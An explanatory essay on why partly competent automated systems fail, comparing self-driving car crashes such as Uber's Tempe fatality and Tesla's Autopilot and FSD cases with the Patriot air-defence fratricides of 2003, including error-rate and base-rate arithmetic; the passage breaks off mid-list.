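# The safety of partly competent AI in cars and anti-aircraft systems

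## The systems and what it means to be partly competent

Software in self-driving cars and automated air-defence weapons reads sensors and controls machines that can kill, often acting faster than a human can correct it. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) reports that at least 89 armed forces operate air-defence systems. By February 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was selling about 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American cities, according to Claims Journal (2026). Both kinds of machine work correctly nearly all the time, but both have hit people they should not have hit. In January 2026, US regulators opened investigations after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 to about 6 miles per hour before the impact. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Iraq shot down a British Tornado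 jet and killed both crew after the battery's computer mistook the jet for an incoming missile, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

The Patriot was clearly wrong, but it is still unclear whether the Waymo car could have done better. In both events, the machine had seconds at most to identify an object and decide how to respond, and nobody was well placed to catch a mistake.

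### The control loop

Cars and air-defence systems run the same loop. Sensors detect the surroundings, and software links successive readings of the same object into a track, a record of its position, motion and presumed identity. The software then classifies the object, predicts where it will go, chooses an action, carries it out, and starts again with the readings that have arrived in the meantime.

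| Step | Automated driving system | Air-defence system |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Cameras, radar and lidar (ranging by laser) | Search and tracking radars |
| Form tracks | Follow each vehicle and pedestrian over time | Compute each object's trajectory and velocity |
| Classify | Cyclist, school bus, red light | Aircraft or missile, friend or enemy |
| Predict | Where each road user will be in the next seconds | Where the object is heading and where an interceptor could meet it |
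| Choose | A path and speed for the car | Whether to engage, and which object first |
| Act | Steer, brake, accelerate | Launch and guide the interceptor |

An error in one step on this list affects the steps after it. If the software misclassifies an object, the outcome may be fatal even if every later step works as its engineers intended.

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving within stated conditions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the components of one such system. One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. Another, a model trained on images and language together, interprets rare scenes. For example, it can prompt the car to turn around when a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, even if the lane is physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to predict what other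 road users will do and generate trajectories, which a separate layer of software checks. The models on board are compressed versions of larger ones that are too big to run in a car in real time. The need to respond quickly therefore limits how capable the software can be, as well as how long it can compute.

Bode and Watts describe four main parts of an air-defence system: radars, a command module that processes their data, launchers, and interceptors, which may be missiles or bullets. The system assesses an object by comparing its path with approved engagement zones, which take account of the known routes of civilian and friendly aircraft. Many systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer correctly. An aircraft that does not answer is not necessarily hostile, since its transponder may be broken or switched off. The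 Patriot is a land-based system used against aircraft and missiles. Aegis is the combat system of US Navy warships and can also defend against ballistic missiles. Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a fast-firing gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence.

Bode and Watts put the response time of many close-in weapons, from detection to engagement in automatic mode, at around six seconds, and that of the longer-range Russian S-400 at nine or ten seconds. These figures come from open sources, including some manufacturers' marketing, and the true times may differ.

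A car may have much less. Suppose the Waymo car in Santa Monica braked at 7 metres per second squared, a typical hard stop on dry asphalt. It would have slowed from 17 to 6 miles per hour in about 0.7 seconds, over 3.6 metres, and would have stopped half a metre further on. At 17 miles per hour a car covers half a metre in less than a tenth of a second, so on these assumptions, braking that much earlier would have stopped the car at the point of impact.

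### How much the human still does

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines levels of automation by the roles that a design assigns to the human and the machine. Actual behaviour does not change the level. For example, a driver who stops watching the road while the software controls speed still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

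- **Level 2:** the software steers and controls speed while a human remains the driver and must watch the road. This is driver assistance, however capable it looks.
- **Level 3:** the software does the whole task of driving within its conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the software also copes with its own failures. If it cannot continue, it must bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, without human help.

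Level 3 exists because driving and recovering from a fault are different abilities. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), an earlier edition of the standard, notes that a system that can do all the driving within its domain may not be able to handle every situation in which it has to stop driving. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 has since become less sharp, because the 2021 edition recognises that a Level 3 system may perform some of this recovery itself, as Autonomous Vehicle International reports. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment.

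A level describes a feature but is a poor guide to how well that feature drives. Readers also need to know the feature's operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that engineers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A Level 4 car that can only circle a quiet business park may be much less skilled at driving than a Level 2 system that can handle most of a country's motorways.

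Air-defence weapons have modes rather than the levels used for cars. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after a human authorises the engagement, which engineers call having a human in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless a human stops it, which puts the human on the loop. An operator can also abort the missile in flight.

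Bode and Watts, by contrast, count a human who approves a target selected by the machine as already on the loop, because when the weapon works at machine speed, approval can shrink in practice to a brief chance to object. Six seconds leaves little time for anything more. The human's role also depends on the owner's rules. Phalanx has an automatic mode, but Lord Astor of Hever told the British Parliament in 2014 that in UK service a human must authorise it to fire.

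The Patriot's mode now depends on how the system classifies the target. US Army doctrine, as Brookings summarises it, allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but crews typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) in automatic mode. Automatic mode makes sense for these missiles given their speed. But if the computer mistakes an aircraft for one of them, as it did with the Tornado, the aircraft also loses part of its human protection.

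Cars have no real counterpart to the semi-automatic mode, since nobody approves each steering action before the car takes it. A Level 2 driver is a human on the loop, who must notice an error and override it while the car is moving.

### False alarms and missed detections

A classifier can make two kinds of error: a false alarm, in which it treats something harmless as a threat or an obstacle, and a missed detection, in which it fails to recognise a real one. For a given sensor and classifier, reducing one kind of error increases the other, and a small invented example shows why.

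In a simple model, the software scores every object by how threatening it looks. Harmless objects score 0 on average and real threats score 3. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so some harmless objects score higher than some real threats. The system acts on any object that scores above a threshold its designers choose.

| Threshold | False alarms per 1,000 harmless objects | Missed detections per 1,000 real threats |
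|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 67 |
| 2 | 23 | 159 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 500 |

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. To reduce both, engineers have to reduce the overlap between the curves by using better sensors, a better classifier or more observation time.

The table leaves out how common real threats are, which affects the share of alarms that are false. In the first thirty days of the 2003 war, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks amid 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to a Defense Science Board report that Brookings cites. If each sortie counts as one harmless object, the strictest threshold in the table would produce about 55 false alarms and catch four or five of the missiles. More than nine in ten alarms would be false, even though only about one in 740 harmless objects would trigger one.

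The real Patriots did far better than this invented classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Hawley counts two fratricides (the military term for attacks on one's own or allied forces) among eleven engagements. That is nearly one error for every five times the system fired, but only about one in 20,000 sorties. The second figure understates the risk, since many of those aircraft never came near a battery. Such a system can be more dangerous than its error rate suggests, largely because the rate depends on whether errors are divided by all sorties or only by engagements.

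The errors also differ in how much harm they do. A car that brakes for a drifting plastic bag usually causes annoyance and sometimes a rear-end collision, while a pedestrian the car fails to detect may die. With an anti-aircraft battery, a false alarm and a missed threat can both kill people.

### What partial competence is

A partly competent system handles most situations correctly without help but fails in some that its operators cannot reliably foresee. Both parts of this definition matter because operators would not trust a system that failed often, and a system that failed only in known conditions, such as snow, would need little more than a rule against using it in those conditions. Hawley calls the Patriot's engagement algorithms "brittle", meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

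An automated car can fail inside its operational design domain. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, met a school bus that was loading children, on a dry road in clear daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes what happened. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a query to remote assistance, a service in which a person elsewhere advises the car without steering it, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. The car had behaved correctly until it asked for help, so machine and human failed together, in a way that would have been hard to predict from the weather or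 the location.

Three other causes of harm look similar from outside:

- **Broken parts.** A dead radar or a failed brake line is a fault that a mechanic can repair. After a failure of competence there may be nothing to repair, because every component did what its makers built it to do.
- **Hostile interference.** An enemy who jams a radar, or a prankster who alters a road sign, creates the failure on purpose. Partly competent systems fail without any such help, though an adversary can look for their weak spots.
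- **Deliberate misuse.** A driver who sleeps behind a Level 2 system, or a commander who knowingly fires on an airliner, has made a choice that better perception would not correct.

Real accidents often combine these causes. The Patriot battery that hit the Tornado misclassified it, but the battery also lacked communications equipment that was still in transit, and the IFF check failed. In such cases, partial competence is the part of the explanation that would remain if the equipment had arrived and the transponder had worked.

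### Where the two domains part

When a car's AI is uncertain, the car can usually stop. Stopping is seldom perfectly safe, but on most streets it is safer than driving on. An anti-aircraft battery that holds fire, however, may be hit, or may let through a missile aimed at the people it protects.

Cars and anti-aircraft systems differ just as much in experience. Waymo (2026) reported in March that its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. By the end of June 2026, they had driven a total of 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car). The Patriot had eleven engagements in the whole 2003 campaign. Engineers who work on cars can therefore watch rare errors accumulate and correct them, while armed forces have to learn from exercises, simulations and a few disasters. Other road users also mostly want the car to recognise them, whereas enemy pilots don't want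 to be recognised.

The software differs too, although the label "AI" is used for both older automation and learned models. In older automation, programmers write the rules, such as one that classifies an object as a missile if it follows a certain path at a certain speed outside certain zones. A learned model's behaviour depends instead on a very large number of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. After an accident, investigators can read a written rule and find the condition that misfired, but they have to test a learned model with different inputs and look for gaps in its training data. There will always be some gaps. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, whom Brookings quotes, argues that battlefields will always vary more than the data engineers use to build and verify a system.

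Both Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved the older kind of system. One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system meant for nuclear war at the edge of space, where there were far fewer friendly aircraft to mistake for targets. In 2021, Bode and Watts still listed machine learning in such command modules as a possibility for future systems. The car accidents involved learned perception, although hand-written logic often controlled how the car responded. They range from an Uber test car's killing of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 to Waymo's recent trouble with school buses.

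## How a self-driving car misjudges what is in front of it

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, which included a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The system reported no sensor faults on that trip. A radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

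### Tempe, second by second

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct its approach to the pedestrian. The software used the label "other" for objects it could not identify.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
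| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |
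| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The class mattered because the software used it to predict where an object was going. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, treated it as static, and ignored it unless it lay directly in the car's path. The software also refined its prediction using the object's tracking history of recorded positions, but it discarded that history whenever the classification changed.

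A person walking beside a bicycle, seen from the side at night, fitted none of the software's classes well, so the label kept changing. Each time it changed, the software discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. Based on the lane widths in the report, she covered roughly 9 metres between the first detection and the impact, or about 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A tracker that ignored the label and extended her path would have predicted, seconds before the impact, that she would be in the car's lane.

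The car could have stopped in those seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres from the point of collision. Stopping in that distance from 44.8 mph required braking at 2.7 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary. Even at 2.5 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped by braking at about 4.2 metres per second squared.

The car kept its speed, apart from slowing slightly for a right turn at the next junction. About 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed the object, a woman on foot, partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked into the space the car would have steered through. The software now classed the situation as an emergency and held off braking for one second. It then sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down at her phone, took the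 wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### Why each choice looked reasonable

Uber's engineers called the one-second delay "action suppression". They defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed (a limit on jerk, which passengers feel as a jolt). During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The human operator could also take over, but the software did not alert the operator that the delay had begun.

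Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The fear had some basis. A car usually sees a real obstacle from far off and slows gently, so a hazard that appears suddenly and demands maximum braking is more likely than most to be a software error. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars also had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. The figures don't show how many of those followed needless braking.

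If the hazard remained after one second, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision within its limits. It would not brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The NTSB concluded that this design increased the risk of testing on public roads. The rule makes sense only if someone else will brake, and Uber relied on the operator to do so.

Removing the delay alone would probably have changed little, although it gets most of the attention in accounts of the crash. With 1.2 seconds left, the car had about 22 metres to go, and at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared it needed 27 metres to stop. If the jerk limit had also applied, immediate braking would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. Police estimated that the Volvo itself could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, but brakes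 take a moment to reach full force, so a slow impact would still have been likely. The collision was therefore unavoidable mainly under the limits Uber had set, and the software had done far more harm earlier by repeatedly discarding its tracking history.

It is less clear why the system threw away the earlier positions, but the engineers probably reasoned that a changed label might mean those positions belonged to a different object and would corrupt the new prediction. That is sensible when a label changes once and then settles, but it fails badly when the label keeps switching.

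The software also did not properly account for people crossing away from crosswalks. It assigned them no goal, but if it continuously classified them as pedestrians, it could use their observed speed to predict that they would cross. Consistent, correct classification might therefore have saved the woman despite this gap in the design. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away, and signs on the median told people to use it, but the city later counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch in one day. A music event nearby probably raised the number, but pedestrians on that road were still foreseeable.

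Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because Volvo had not designed the brake module to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With Volvo's system on, the car would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, partly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at under 10 mph.

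That result should be treated with some caution because Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which Volvo's system could handle pedestrians. Still, Volvo's simpler system, which had a narrower job, would very likely have done better than the elaborate one that replaced it.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber also made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving.

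### Stationary and crossing objects

Uber's software misinterpreted good data. Tesla's crashes at Williston, Florida, and Mountain View, California, show a failure earlier in the control loop, where software discounts a sensor reading because most similar readings are harmless.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, a Tesla Model S drove into a tractor-trailer that was crossing the highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed Autopilot to recognise a truck crossing the car's path, and that Autopilot neither braked nor gave a warning.

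Radar is part of the explanation. A car's radar measures how quickly the distance to an object is shrinking. A car travelling at 74 mph approaches every stationary object ahead of it at 74 mph, so this measurement alone cannot distinguish a parked truck from a bridge, an overhead sign or a drain cover. Car radars of that period also measured height poorly, so they could not easily separate a sign above the road from a truck across it. Because a car that braked for every such reading would have braked at every bridge, designers had the software give little weight to objects that appeared stationary and track the moving ones, which works well for keeping a safe distance from traffic.

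Such a radar measures only motion towards or away from the car, so a crossing truck looks almost stationary to it. If a truck is crossing at 5 metres per second, 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to one side, its own movement changes its distance from the car by only about half a metre per second. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said after the Williston crash that the radar tuned out what looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid false braking. Like Uber's engineers, Tesla reduced false braking at the risk of missing a rare real obstacle.

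Cameras could in principle have resolved this, but collision avoidance software of the time was mostly built to recognise the backs of vehicles. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his testimony to the US Senate as chairman of the NTSB, Sumwalt (2019) said that partial automation had difficulty detecting crossing vehicles on highways with junctions. Tesla instructed drivers to use Autopilot only on roads without cross traffic, but the software let them use it elsewhere. In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 was involved in another fatal crash in very similar circumstances at Delray Beach, Florida.

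On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car along a highway in Mountain View when it steered left into the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit ramp. The software had probably mistaken the wedge's boundary line for a lane marking. With no car ahead any longer, the cruise control accelerated towards the speed the driver had set. The car hit a damaged crash cushion, the barrier at the point of the wedge, at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed its collision avoidance to detect such a barrier. Traffic almost never drives towards these barriers, but a separate error in following the lane sent this car into one.

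The problem continued after those early systems. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reports that in August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles or other parts of an emergency scene. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars to change how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. It left changes to how the cars recognized parked vehicles to other updates.

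On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through the cones and flares of a highway closure in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Tesla's newer driving software engaged. Investigators had not confirmed that the software was active, so the crash is weak evidence about what the software can recognise.

### Glare, fog and dust

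The newer software is Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which is driver assistance despite its name. It uses only cameras. Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021 and added a degradation detection system in its place, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is too poor.

NHTSA opened an investigation of this warning system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that in one of them, a 2021 Model Y with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Transport Topics notes that this analysis could give the agency grounds to seek a recall.

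NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Software has difficulty detecting that it has missed an object, because a missed object produces no signal. If fog hides a stopped car, the image may differ very little from an image of an empty road in fog. The software has to determine from the image as a whole that finding no vehicle doesn't mean the road is clear, and it must warn the driver early enough to act. If the threshold for warning is too low, the software will warn on every bright morning and drivers will learn to ignore it.

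Tesla began developing an improved detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it told the regulator about a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a new way of reading its camera sensors, "direct photon-counting", had eliminated the problem of glare. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the updated detector or which cars had it. There may have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them consistently.

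The case was still open in late 2026, with NHTSA examining six more incidents. On 2 July, it sent Tesla a detailed request for information. NHTSA extended the original 12 August deadline for some of the answers, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' chronology of the case, which runs to mid-October, lists neither a recall nor a closure.

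### Why rare situations dominate what is left

Uber's test fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Most of what could happen on it had presumably happened already, and engineers had been able to fix the errors that kept recurring. As engineers fix recurring errors, those that remain come increasingly from unusual situations.

Suppose a car meets a million situations. Of these, 999,000 are common, and the software mishandles 1 in 1,000 of them. The other 1,000 are rare, and it mishandles 1 in 10. That makes 999 errors in common situations and 100 in rare ones, so rare situations cause about 9% of the total. Engineers then make the software a hundred times better in common situations. That leaves about 10 errors in common situations and the same 100 in rare ones, which are now about 91% of the total. The car is about ten times safer overall, but even perfect handling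 of common situations would remove only the last 10 errors.

Progress then slows because there are many kinds of rare situation. If those 1,000 rare situations divide evenly into 500 kinds, each kind turns up twice in a million. To collect 100 examples of one kind, the fleet must encounter 50 million situations, and solving that kind completely removes only one error per five million situations. Engineers can speed this up by simulating rare events or staging them on test tracks, but only for events they have thought of. Better general skills help more. A tracker that follows any moving object, whatever its class, would have helped with a person pushing a bicycle, and would also help with a wheelchair or a runaway shopping trolley.

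According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, the new version of Tesla's software should be better at recognising small animals, road debris, potholes and deep puddles. Tesla claims that a retrained vision component improves its measure of critical interventions by a factor of 25, but it did not publish the underlying numbers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the gain came from common or rare situations. Musk has conceded that cameras struggle to pick out small animals on dark roads, as Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp* reports.

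### What extra sensors do and do not cure

Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's use only cameras. Cameras capture colour, text and fine detail, which a car needs to read a traffic light, but they need light, and the car has to infer distance from their images. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in darkness, fog and dust, but it gives only a coarse picture of shape. Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape precisely, but it cannot detect a sign's colours, and heavy fog or dust scatters its beam.

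The reason to combine cameras and radar is that one may detect what the other misses. If cameras miss 1 obstacle in 1,000 and radar misses 1 in 100, and the misses are independent, both will miss only 1 in 100,000. But independence is a strong assumption. If both also miss just 1 obstacle in 10,000 for a shared reason, such as software that misinterprets the data from either sensor, the car will miss about 11 in 100,000.

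Musk's main objection is that sensors disagree, and the software must then decide which one to rely on. This is a real difficulty, because a car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle also brakes for the false alarms of both, while a car that waits for them to agree misses any obstacle that either one misses. Tesla also argues that people drive using their eyes, so cameras should be enough in principle. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in millions of cars, which can then gather examples of rare events.

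The Tempe crash partly supports both sides. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, but it still killed the woman because its software failed to classify her correctly and predict her path. However, radar and lidar detected her more than five seconds before impact, while she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. A person could probably have seen her earlier than the recording suggests, since the road was lit and investigators found the visibility much better than it looks in the video. Better cameras would also do better. Even so, the extra sensors gave the software several seconds of warning, which it failed to use.

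The car in the Williston crash had radar and still hit the truck, so radar doesn't prevent every such crash. It seems more likely to have helped in the crashes NHTSA is now investigating, because it can follow a vehicle ahead well through fog or dust. A camera-only car has no independent sensor to fall back on when glare or dust hides the road. Still, Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates what nine crashes among millions of cars can show when it calls the cars essentially blind in such conditions.

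The case for using only cameras therefore depends on the car recognising when it cannot see, and then slowing down, as a careful human driver does in fog, or handing over control in time. NHTSA doubts that Tesla's cars can do this. Its July request also demanded an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Basenor's *NHTSA Demands Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' Doc* (2026), a post on a vendor's blog. The title is suggestive, but it does not show what Tesla's engineers had measured or whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

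## How an air-defence system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat

Unlike a car's software, an air-defence system has to judge whose side an object is on as well as what it is, often from tens of kilometres away. Radar gives only the object's position and motion, so software and operators have to infer the rest. In the spring of 2003 they made the wrong inference twice in eleven days, and Patriot batteries killed three allied aviators.

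### How a track gets its identity

The system first classifies an object by how it moves, which radar can measure without the aircraft's cooperation. A ballistic missile falls from a great height, usually much faster than a jet flies. An anti-radiation missile flies fast and straight towards the radar it is homing on. Programmers turn such facts into limits on speed, altitude and trajectory, and the software labels each track according to which limits it fits. The limits have to be wide because the enemy may have several types of missile and radar measurements are never exact, so some aircraft also fit the limits for missiles.

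Suppose a jet is 20 kilometres from a battery at a height of 2,000 metres, descending towards an airfield on a path that, if extended in a straight line, would end at the battery's radar. At 250 metres per second, the jet would take about 80 seconds to get there, while a missile at 700 metres per second would take 29. The system can easily tell the two apart by speed, unless its designers have also allowed for slower missiles, or for missiles that have burned their fuel and are slowing down. In that case, the jet may match a missile in both path and speed. Watching a little longer would show that it is a jet, because the pilot will level off. But a crew that suspects a missile has less than half a minute to stop it, and the interceptor needs part of that time to reach its target.

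IFF adds evidence that does not depend on how the aircraft flies. The battery sends a coded query, the aircraft's transponder returns a coded answer, and the software attaches the answer to a track. The battery's equipment must work, the transponder must be on, both sides must hold the current codes, the aircraft's wings or body must not block the signal, and the software must attach the answer to the right track. If each condition holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 5% of friendly aircraft will seem not to answer. The 99% figure is invented to show that a check can be fairly unreliable even when each part of it is reliable. How much a missing answer counts against an aircraft depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying.

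Commanders can also reserve corridors for friendly aircraft, so that air-defence crews treat a track inside one as probably friendly. This works without any electronics on the aircraft, but the pilot has to keep to the route and the air-defence crew needs a current map of it. A pilot who is short of fuel or flying a damaged jet may have to leave the corridor and fly straight home. An enemy who discovers the corridor can use it too.

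Finally, another unit may already know what the object is. The crew of a radar plane that tracked a jet from takeoff at an allied base can pass on its identity, and aircraft can report their own positions over a data link such as Link 16, which US and allied forces use. The receiving software must then determine whether the friendly aircraft in the message and the unknown object on its own radar are the same. If the two positions differ by more than the software allows, the display will show one aircraft as two objects, one friendly and one unknown, and someone may fire at the unknown one.

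### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the 2003 war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary. It was assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, so a battery that identified an allied jet correctly had no reason to fire at it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) recounts that both jets became targets because the software misclassified them as missiles, each of a different kind.

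On 22 March, the software classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. This meant that the crew were probably its target, so they fired in self-defence. They had little other information, because the IFF check failed and the battery's communications equipment was still in transit.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had classified the aircraft as a tactical ballistic missile, a short-range type that falls steeply onto its target. A carrier jet doesn't fly like that, so this error is harder to understand than the first one. False missile tracks were occurring at the time. A radar network can produce a track where there is no missile, for example when nearby radars interfere with each other or when software joins echoes from separate objects into one track. Such a track can have a speed and slope that no real object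 in the area has. An interceptor fired at a false track can still hit a real aircraft if its guidance picks one up nearby.

The public record still does not fully explain how the F/A-18 got its label. The Defense Science Board kept its full report secret and warned in its published summary that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on its radar after the radar had targeted the jet. A fighter's receivers can detect that a radar is tracking it, but the pilot still has to infer who is operating that radar. IFF is little help, because a battery can query a jet but the jet generally cannot query the battery. Both sides were interpreting a threatening signal from an unidentified source, with seconds to act.

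The board found three main shortfalls. First, the encrypted form of IFF then in use "performed very poorly", which was no surprise after similar failures in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Second, Patriot batteries were isolated. There were no links for routinely sharing tracks with radar planes and Aegis ships, and no software to match tracks from different sensors, although people tended to assume that such sharing was routine. A battery's closest connection was to its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that was weak. Third, the system operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software.

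Hawley reports that the Patriot's engagement logic had also misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests before the war. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, there was little urgency to address it. Users continued to believe that the system would not mistake aircraft for missiles, but it did so in both shootdowns.

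The testers could have told the operators what kind of error to expect, though not when it would happen or which aircraft it would involve. The failures were harder for the operators to predict because the Army had not passed on what its own tests had found.

The Patriot also did its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes because enough other sensors had observed them, and it judged the ninth a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces, who had feared chemical warheads. Narrower limits for what counted as a missile might have spared the two jets, but nobody has shown publicly that the Patriot would still have recognised all nine missiles.

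### Why most alarms can be false

The board described the 41,000 sorties and nine missile attacks of 2003 as 4,000 friends for every enemy, though the division gives nearer 4,600.

A classifier that recognises 99% of real missiles would raise an average of 8.9 correct alarms from nine missiles. The average number of false alarms would be the 41,000 sorties multiplied by the chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile. The error rates here are illustrative because the Patriot's real ones are not public.

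| Chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 8.9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 8.9 | 32% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 4% |

If a classifier correctly identifies 999 in 1,000 friendly aircraft, about four in five of its alarms would still be for friendly aircraft, because they far outnumber missiles. An operator who trusted every alarm would shoot down far more allies than missiles. Even with a tenfold lower error rate, about three in ten alarms would be false. For only one alarm in 100 to be false, the classifier could mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat no more than about once in 450,000 sorties.

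A second check helps a lot if it fails independently of the first. For the first row, suppose that 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query and that missiles never answer. Of the 41 friendly aircraft that cause false alarms, 39 will answer correctly, and the crew can dismiss those alarms. About two of the eleven remaining alarms, or 19%, will be for friendly aircraft. This matches the Patriot's record of two fratricides in eleven engagements only by coincidence, because the rates used here are invented.

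If the battery's own IFF equipment is faulty, no aircraft will seem to answer, so all 41 false alarms will remain and four in five alarms will again be for friendly aircraft. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will be worse off than one with no IFF, because it will take each missing reply as further evidence of an enemy.

The calculation leaves out several things, and they do not all point the same way:

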